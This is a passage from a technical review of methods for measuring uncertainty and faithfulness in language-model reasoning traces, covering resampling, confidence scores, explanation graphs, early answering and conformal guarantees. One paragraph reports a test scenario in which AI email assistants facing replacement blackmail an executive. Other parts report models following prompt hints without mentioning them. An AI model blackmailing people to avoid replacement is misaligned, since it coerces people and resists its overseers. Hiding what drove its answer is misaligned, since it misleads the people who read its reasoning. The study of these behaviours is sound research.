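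Σ p(w)² oₜ,w(k) (1 − oₜ,w(k)) / S

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each leads to answer k half the time, then with 30 completions per token the estimated probability of k has a standard error of about 0.07. The paper reports that, with much more sampling, the outcome distribution becomes smooth at almost every position except a few major forks. This supports the existence of forks but suggests that many of the smaller jumps seen with fewer samples are noise.

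### The importance of a sentence

Later work on reasoning models mostly resamples at sentences. Bogdan and Macar note that a trace has 10 to 30 times as many tokens as sentences, and that sentences can be sorted by their role, such as planning or calculating. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied ten competition mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

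They compared three measures of a sentence's importance. Forced-answer importance interrupts the trace before and after the sentence, makes the model answer at once, and measures how far the answers change. Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning instead. It compares continuations that start before the sentence with continuations that start after it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

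KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln (P(a) / Q(a))

P is the distribution of final answers when the model rewrites the sentence, and Q is the distribution when the sentence stays. For the third measure, counterfactual importance, P is calculated only from continuations that replace the sentence with one that has a different meaning. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original sentence, measured with an embedding model, is below the median.

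The second step of the exhibition example shows why this filter matters. With the step in place, 90 percent of continuations reach 14 and, say, the other 10 percent reach 13. When the model generates the step again in 100 continuations, 60 percent reach 14, and the divergence is 0.31 nats. But 60 of the 100 simply repeat the original step. If 90 percent of those repeats reach 14, only 6 of the remaining 40 continuations do, and using only those 40 raises the divergence to 1.55 nats. The divergence is infinite if an answer appears without the step but never with it, so zero counts sometimes need a small correction.

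Calculations had the greatest forced-answer importance, while planning and backtracking sentences had the greatest counterfactual importance, probably because a plan often determines which calculation follows. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until, in its 13th sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion it needed to answer correctly.

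A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern across sentence types on the same problems. The researchers also blocked the first model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects correlated with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. A perfect match was unlikely because the resampling results include indirect effects and random error. There is good evidence that plans matter more than routine calculations in these traces, but the study used only ten problems of middling difficulty, so it can't show how widely this holds.

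### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times one has to resample before its content stops reappearing. Its counterfactual++ importance metric measures the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the content never returns.

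They applied both measures to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it faces replacement and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as those saying the assistant must survive, disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had more effect. The simpler counterfactual importance, which does not allow for repetition, had been roughly equal for all types of sentence.

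The study also compared resampled sentences with sentences that researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere. To introduce doubt, researchers can insert a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", or sample until the model expresses doubt itself. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of resampled ones, and resampled sentences changed the final decision more. On mathematics problems, though, the model ignored 32.3 percent of resampled sentences and only 9.2 percent of handwritten ones. Resampling is still the better way to learn what the model would do by itself, even when handwritten sentences have a larger immediate effect.

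### Three confidence scores on the same traces

To test whether a model's wording is as confident as its behaviour, Gani and colleagues compare next steps instead of final answers. A judge model rates how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1. The match between wording and behaviour is one minus the gap between this rating and a confidence score.

They use three such scores. The hidden-state score is the running confidence from RCC, and the token score is adapted from DeepConf. For the resampling score, they examine at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last. They draw ten continuations of up to 200 tokens from just before each of these steps, then use a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to check whether each continuation is consistent with the original step.

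The study covers seven models and five datasets, with about 750 to 1,000 questions in each main setting. It reports all three scores only for DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained on traces from a much larger model, and QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives their average confidence.

| Dataset | R1-8B, hidden state | R1-8B, token | R1-8B, resampling | QwQ, hidden state | QwQ, token | QwQ, resampling |
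|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.809 |
| MuSR (stories) | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.806 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate exams) | 0.753 | 0.843 | 0.663 | 0.859 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |
| Average | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.694 | 0.760 |

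On average, the token score is the highest of the three for R1-8B and the lowest for QwQ, which affects the paper's main result. R1-8B's wording matches its confidence better than QwQ's under the hidden-state score (0.771 against 0.734) and the token score (0.784 against 0.759), but slightly worse under resampling (0.660 against 0.674).

#### How much the scale explains

The change in order is partly an artefact of scaling. DeepConf's token score has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8, a value they chose from the range they saw in early experiments, and cap the result at 1. Ignoring the cap, the average scores before division are about 6.1 for R1-8B and 5.6 for QwQ. Dividing by less than about 6.8 would put the token score first for both models, and dividing by more than about 9.0 would put it last for both. The order of the three scores differs between the models only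 for divisors between those values.

The token score is higher for R1-8B on average and on four of the five datasets, while the hidden-state and resampling scores are higher for QwQ on all five. Rescaling can't remove this disagreement about which model is more confident, because dividing every token score by the same number doesn't change which model's score is higher, although the cut-off makes the arithmetic approximate.

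The choice of divisor also barely affects rank correlations. Across traces, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with the token score and only 0.10 with the resampling score. Ten continuations give a noisy estimate of the resampling score, which lowers its correlation somewhat, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two scores respond to different things. The token score probably follows the wording more closely because it depends directly on how predictable the words are.

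#### Stability without correctness

Stability under resampling was a poor guide to accuracy. R1-8B answered 63 percent of the AIME questions and 6 percent of the HLE questions correctly, yet its average stability was 0.734 on AIME and only slightly lower, 0.653, on HLE. A short wrong argument can also be more stable than a long, careful one. In one story, a character moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the model has to predict where someone who did not see the move would look for it. QwQ gave the wrong answer in three steps with a stability of 1.000, while R1-8B gave the right answer after 147 steps with a stability of 0.535.

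The other models' wording was compared mostly with their token and hidden-state scores. Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces made its wording on graduate exam questions less decisive, from 0.804 to 0.463, but raised its token score from 0.739 to 0.787 and its hidden-state score from 0.841 to 0.888. The model sounded more hesitant but was no less certain by either measure. Prompts that asked models to express their uncertainty accurately often improved their answers, but on average hardly changed how well their wording matched their confidence.

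### Errors in the comparison

A resampling score also includes the mistakes of whatever judges the continuations. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the truly consistent continuations and a share b of the inconsistent ones. A step with true stability s then has an expected score of

measured stability = as + b(1 − s)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, a true stability of 0.9 is measured as 0.84 and a true stability of 0.5 as 0.60, so the judge's errors make steps look closer in stability than they are. A judge may also be more lenient with one model's style. If both models had a true stability of 0.7 and a was 0.9, false acceptance rates of 17 percent for R1-8B and 43 percent for QwQ would produce the averages in the table.

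Gani and colleagues say that the small Qwen judge performed comparably to a Gemini model. They checked the decisiveness judge against human ratings, but report no such check for the consistency judge. The consistency judge is prompted only to decide whether an assertion is consistent with a context, so a continuation that takes a different but compatible route may count as agreement. A step such as "Let me check that" makes no claim, so it is also unclear how to judge it. Marking a sample from each model by hand would show whether the judge's error rates differ between models.

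The original traces used a temperature of 0.6 and the continuations used 0.8, which makes the continuations more varied. For example, if the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 0.91 at 0.6 and 0.85 at 0.8. Part of the measured instability therefore comes from the change in temperature.

### What resampling costs

Sampling ten continuations of up to 200 tokens at each of 20 steps generates at most 40,000 tokens per trace, plus 200 continuations to judge. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer they analysed. Resampling 100 times at each of the 144 sentences in an average *Thought Anchors* trace would take about 30 million tokens, if the continuations average half the length of the trace. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation of their approach, and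 consider the approach better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works.

Gani and colleagues tested their limit of 20 steps per trace by repeatedly selecting 20 from a larger set of up to 100. Dataset averages barely changed. But 20 steps from a trace of 147 include only about 12 percent of the steps between the first and last, so a search for one faulty step would usually miss it. The score for any single step is also imprecise, because ten continuations give a standard error of 0.14 if the true stability is 0.7.

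Some methods make better use of a fixed amount of compute. *Forking Fast* resamples at intervals and estimates the outcomes in between. Macar and colleagues resampled across many traces to study how Qwen3-8B assesses job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by an average of 2.7 percentage points. This approach can estimate the usual effect of a type of sentence, but not the stability of a particular step.

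### Steps that earlier text has settled

A step may be stable only because it follows readily from the earlier text, like the sum 330 + 78 in the invalid trace for 17 × 24. High stability in such a case doesn't show that the model would judge the earlier text to be correct.

This objection also applies to measures of importance. Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a negative decision 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect on it, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Discarding continuations that repeat a step doesn't fully solve the problem, because few remain when the step is firmly settled. If 95 of 100 continuations repeat it, only five show what happens without it, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable.

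A model can also commit to an answer gradually, without any single decisive step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of each trace, and drew 100 continuations. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Measuring each sentence's effect separately would show a series of small changes and could miss their combined effect.

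The objection matters less when the goal is only to test whether a step follows predictably from the preceding text, because that test is meant to condition on the prefix. To treat stability as confidence in a claim, one should also resample from earlier points, including the question itself. If the claim recurs from every starting point, the model reaches it reliably, though it may still be consistently wrong. A sentence is worth checking if the claim recurs only after it.

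## Comparing whole explanations and checking them against faithfulness

Resampling within a trace tests one step at a time. Another approach is to collect several complete explanations of the same answer and measure how much they agree. The main studies tested this agreement score against faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so these studies used a substitute measure, and their results depend on how closely that measure tracks faithfulness.

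### Stated confidence and agreement between steps

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure uncertainty in explanations. The researchers asked GPT models to explain their answers to 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of arithmetic word problems and two of common-sense questions. They measured confidence by having the models state a percentage for their explanations, and by checking how consistent the explanations were across ten paraphrases of the question or across five samples at a temperature of 1.

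Stated confidence averaged 94 percent and hardly varied, so it could not show which explanations to check. In the paper's example about counting peaches, the model states 100 percent confidence in every step.

To compare explanations with different numbers of steps, Tanneru and colleagues defined chain-of-thought agreement. For each step in one explanation, an entailment model looks for an equivalent step in the other. For explanations A and B with N_A and N_B steps,

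agreement(A, B) = (matched steps in A + matched steps in B) / (N_A + N_B)

In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the entailment model matches steps only when they reach the same result. The trace that adds 340 and 68 and the trace that subtracts 17 from 425 share only their final result, 408, so two of their five combined steps match and the agreement is 0.40. The first trace also shares only 408 with the faulty trace that adds 330 and 78, so their agreement is 2/6, or 0.33. A different valid method therefore lowers agreement almost as much as two miscalculations do. The formula also ignores the order of the steps, so an explanation would agree perfectly with the same steps in reverse order.

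Tanneru and colleagues report that correct answers came with more consistent explanations, but their significance tests give this limited support. The difference between right and wrong answers reached the usual 5 percent level in none of ten comparisons with GPT-3.5 and in four of ten with InstructGPT, an older model. They also report that more consistent explanations were more faithful, which held for four of the five datasets. But they measured faithfulness once per dataset, so this trend rests on five points and can't show whether more consistent explanations are more faithful within a dataset.

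### Explanations as graphs

Da and colleagues wanted a measure that takes account of how the steps connect. Their method has five stages:

1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer. If the question is what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia, these include where each country is and how the Earth's tilt affects the seasons.
2. The model answers each sub-question briefly.
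3. Guided by worked examples, the model links the answers into a graph that runs from the question to the conclusion.
4. The researchers collect ten such explanations per question and compute an edit distance between each pair of graphs, which is the lowest cost of turning one into the other.
5. The variance of these distances is the uncertainty score.

The edit distance compares statements using embeddings of their text. Replacing one statement with another adds one minus their similarity to the distance, and an algorithm pairs up the statements to make the total as small as possible. Deleting an unpaired statement adds one minus its average similarity to the rest of its own graph, so removing a near-repetition adds little. The published formula includes this deletion term only for unpaired statements in the first graph. If a six-step explanation contains all of a three-step one, the distance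 from the short explanation to the long one can therefore be zero while the distance from the long one to the short one is not.

A more serious problem is that variance measures how uneven the distances are, not how large they are. Suppose the distance between two explanations is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The table shows four possible sets of ten explanations. Its last column follows the formula literally, so it includes the zero distance from each explanation to itself.

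| Ten explanations | Average distance between pairs | Variance over pairs | Variance over the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All different from one another | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both calculations give ten unrelated explanations a lower uncertainty score than nine identical explanations and one different one. The average distance ranks the four cases correctly. Real distances are rarely all equal, so the variance-based score will seldom fail this completely. Two of the paper's baselines also use a variance, so outperforming them does not show that variance is a sound choice.

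The model also writes these graphs on request, by answering a list of sub-questions, so they may not match the reasoning it would have written or used if it had only been asked the original question.

#### The reported correlations

Da and colleagues tested the score on school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). They computed its correlation with a faithfulness score based on early answering, a test explained below. They expect less uncertain explanations to be more faithful, so they treat a more negative correlation as better. The table compares the graph score with chain-of-thought agreement and with the variance of entailment-based distances. The DeepSeek-R1 model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs.

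| Model | GSM8K, graph | GSM8K, agreement | GSM8K, entailment | BoolQ, graph | BoolQ, agreement | BoolQ, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.22 | −0.40 | 0.68 | −0.29 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.09 |

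The graph score has the most negative correlation in only six of the ten cases, although Da and colleagues state that it consistently outperforms the baselines. On GSM8K, agreement does better with DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, and the graph score's correlation with Phi-4 has the wrong sign. On BoolQ, the entailment baseline does better with GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. Da and colleagues attribute the weaker results for Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B to difficulty producing well-formed graphs, although the graph score beat every baseline with Llama 3 8B. Even the best correlation, −0.43, accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the faithfulness score.

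The agreement columns are also hard to interpret. The paper's appendix defines this baseline as agreement, which is high when explanations are consistent, and doesn't mention reversing the sign. If the correlations use the values as defined, a positive correlation would be good, and the −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 would be the baseline's worst result instead of its best. The paper's claim of consistent superiority fails either way, because the entailment baseline's results on BoolQ don't depend on the sign of the agreement values.

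### What early answering measures

Early answering comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The researcher cuts off an explanation after each step, makes the model answer at once, and records whether this early answer matches the final one. If it already matches after the first step, the rest may be post-hoc reasoning, written to justify an answer that the model had already settled on. Da and colleagues turn this into a score for an explanation with n steps:

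faithfulness = 1 − (number of cut-off points where the answer matches) / n

This score measures how much the answer depends on having more of the text, not whether the text is valid. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 without written working will answer 408 after every step of a valid trace, which gives a score of 0. In the faulty trace, the model might answer 398 after "17 × 20 = 330" and 408 after each of the other two steps. The score is then 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, so the faulty trace counts as more faithful than the valid one.

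The score also depends on the number of steps, n. One of the n cut-off points is the end of the explanation, where the answer matches by definition, so the highest possible score is 1 − 1/n. This maximum is 0.5 for two steps and 0.9 for ten. Merging or splitting steps changes the score even if the text stays the same. *CASE* (2026) also asks for an answer before the first sentence, which shows whether the model needed any of the reasoning.

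It is also not obvious that less uncertain explanations should score higher. On an easy question, a model may give the same explanation every time without needing it to reach its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that models depended most on their reasoning in a set of algebra problems and a set of logic problems, and suggests that this may be because they could do little on these tasks without it. If harder questions lead both to more varied explanations and to more dependence on them, a good uncertainty measure would correlate positively with this score, and the criterion in the table would penalise it for responding to difficulty. The 0.68 for entailment distances with DeepSeek-R1 might be an example.

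### Whether traces reflect the computation

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one that carries the information from the prompt to the answer. If the trace is unfaithful, the model can get from the prompt to the answer without it. The paper calls a trace sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model uses that information. A textbook solution to 17 × 24 is sufficient but not necessary if the model recalled 408 from memory. Early answering tests necessity and is a reasonable way to detect an answer that was settled from the start.

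Another common test is to put a hint towards an answer in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer, and reviews other work which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task.

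*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave out the hint and still be part of the computation. Its test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. Macar and colleagues' experiment with hidden hints gives this argument some support, because traces that never mentioned the hint still influenced the answer after the hint was removed. But a reader of such a trace would not learn that the hint had played a part. Whether the answer depends on the trace is a separate question from whether the trace fully reports the causes of the answer, and each test checks only one of these.

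#### Labels from human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human judgments here. Two experts labelled 1,183 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not resolve. The questions covered logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology. The experts labelled 23 percent of the traces with correct answers as unfaithful. They labelled 48 percent of those with wrong answers as faithful, because a trace can accurately report mistaken reasoning.

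Shen and colleagues then tested automatic methods against these labels. The next table gives F1 scores averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Adding a mistake to the trace and checking whether the answer changes | 45 |
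| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 62 |

Early answering was only moderately better than guessing, and it was worse in three of the 16 combinations. Perplexity, the only ordinary uncertainty measure in the comparison, averaged 37 on the eight combinations where it was available, while guessing averaged 40. In this test, the probability a model gave to its explanation did not help identify unfaithful explanations.

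These results do not prove that early answering is wrong and the labels are right, because the experts could not see the models' computation either. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. More than half of the traces labelled unfaithful had "spurious" reasoning, whose steps did not properly connect to the question or the answer, which is close to being invalid. A language model that judges the same text by the same signs has an advantage in matching the experts' labels over a test that measures what the original model does when its trace changes.

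Methods based on internal states could in principle avoid relying on the text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's hidden states, at each layer and throughout the trace, with directions associated with faithful reasoning, then trains a classifier on the results. The classifier still depends on how its training traces were labeled as faithful or unfaithful.

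### Why uncertainty about the text can still be useful

Many people who use an explanation arguably don't need it to be faithful. A student who copies "17 × 20 = 330" learns something false whether or not the model used that line to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should concentrate on making traces valid. It points to debugging, education and AI agents that use tools, where one wrong intermediate step can cause harm even if the final answer is right. Validity is also easier to test than faithfulness, for example by checking arithmetic or rerunning the tool calls.

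This reply is correct for anyone who will act on the text itself. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, because a valid argument for the rejection may have played no part in the model's decision. A measure of the text's uncertainty should therefore be checked against a test of the text, such as steps marked right or wrong, rather than against a faithfulness score, which it has no clear reason to match.

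### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score of any quality into a rule with a limited error rate. One chooses an acceptable rate α and collects n calibration examples in which people or programs have already marked the errors. One then takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of calibration examples where the rule fails) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration examples and α at 0.05, the rule may fail on at most four of them. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same source. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the rule discards more.

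#### Keeping the reliable part of an explanation

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the claims in a solution. Earlier methods removed doubtful claims one at a time, so they could delete a step but keep the conclusion that relied on it. Under coherent factuality, each remaining claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge.

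The method divides a solution into claims and has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. It then samples five more solutions and gives each claim a risk score based on how rarely it appears in them. It removes every claim that scores above the risk threshold, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. The method guarantees that the remaining text is coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds even if the graphs are poor, but good graphs are needed to guarantee that the method is not much stricter than requested.

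On competition mathematics, about 90 percent of the filtered solutions were coherently factual, and they kept close to 80 percent of the original claims. But only 64 percent of the error-free outputs at that level still contained a correct final answer. An output with no claims would satisfy the definition of coherent factuality, and so would a series of true statements unrelated to the question.

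Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered text back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps. At the strictest setting, this lowered the share of outputs with errors from 28 to 10 percent, compared with 26 percent when the text had been filtered one claim at a time.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps only the reasoning steps before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. In one example, a model had to find a percentage of a card collection after some cards were lost and others bought. It did not subtract the lost cards when it computed the new total. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method kept only the correct steps before it. A second model continued from there and reached the right answer.

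Their guarantee limits the chance that the kept part contains a marked error. With α at 0.05, the method kept 97 percent of steps on arithmetic expressions and 82 percent on school mathematics. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, continuing from the kept part gave more accurate answers than the best alternative, by up to 5.5 percentage points. With a Llama model, it did slightly worse than the best alternative on both datasets. The best risk scores came from a model trained to judge mathematical steps. A higher step-level AUROC did not always let the method keep more steps, because one high risk score on an early valid step cuts off everything after it.

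#### Sets of traces and sets of words

The method in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* samples up to 16 traces and returns a set of them with their answers, aiming to include at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. It uses three thresholds, on the average log-probability of each output, the best such value in the set, and the probability of the answer after its trace. With the default settings and α at 0.4, there is at least an 80 percent chance over the choice of calibration data that the method fails on no more than 40 percent of questions. This guarantee doesn't identify which trace in the set is valid, though the sets were small, averaging 2.8 traces for arithmetic questions about images.

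In the experiments, reasoning counted as valid if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.2, which requires fairly low word overlap with a reference explanation. If the reference for 17 × 24 adds 340 and 68, the faulty trace that adds 330 and 78 has a ROUGE-L F1 score of 0.73, counting each number and symbol as a word. The valid trace that subtracts 17 from 425 scores 0.48. Both would pass, so the faulty trace would count as correct reasoning for a correct answer. The paper notes that other checks can replace this one, which would leave the mathematics unchanged but greatly change what the guarantee means in practice.

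Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, use "explanation" more narrowly, to mean a set of important words from the question. Human annotators mark the words in a medical question that matter for the answer. A language model gives each word an importance score, and the method returns the words above a threshold. On average, the returned set misses at most a share α of the marked words. The tests set α to 0.45 and 0.8, which only guarantees that the set includes an average of at least 55 and 20 percent of the marked words, respectively. The guarantee does not apply to reasoning steps, and the marked words are those that people consider important, which may not be the ones the model used.

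| Method | What it returns | What it guarantees | What decides whether the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Claims with the claims they depend on | All claims are deducible, with probability at least 1 − α | Annotators' view of what is deducible |
| Cheung and colleagues | The first part of a trace | A marked error appears with probability at most α | The dataset's step labels |
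| *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* | A set of traces with answers | The set fails on at most a share α of questions, with a chosen confidence | Word overlap with a reference, and the correct answer |
| Li and Huai | Words from the question | At most a share α of the marked words is missing, on average | Annotators' choice of words |

#### What the guarantees leave open

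Each guarantee depends on a standard of correctness that the method itself does not supply. Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need a proof for a schoolchild. Cheung and colleagues say that their method controls agreement with the labels and does not certify truth or faithfulness. If the steps in the same trace were labelled under a different convention, the certified text would be different.

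The error rates are also averages over many cases. If 80 percent of questions are easy and 20 percent are hard, an overall error rate of 5 percent could mean 1 percent on the easy questions and 21 percent on the hard ones. Cheung and colleagues found higher risk for the longest traces and harder problems. Researchers can calibrate separately for each group if each has enough labelled examples. Changing the model, the prompt or the kind of question can break exchangeability, and researchers then have to collect new labels and choose the threshold again.
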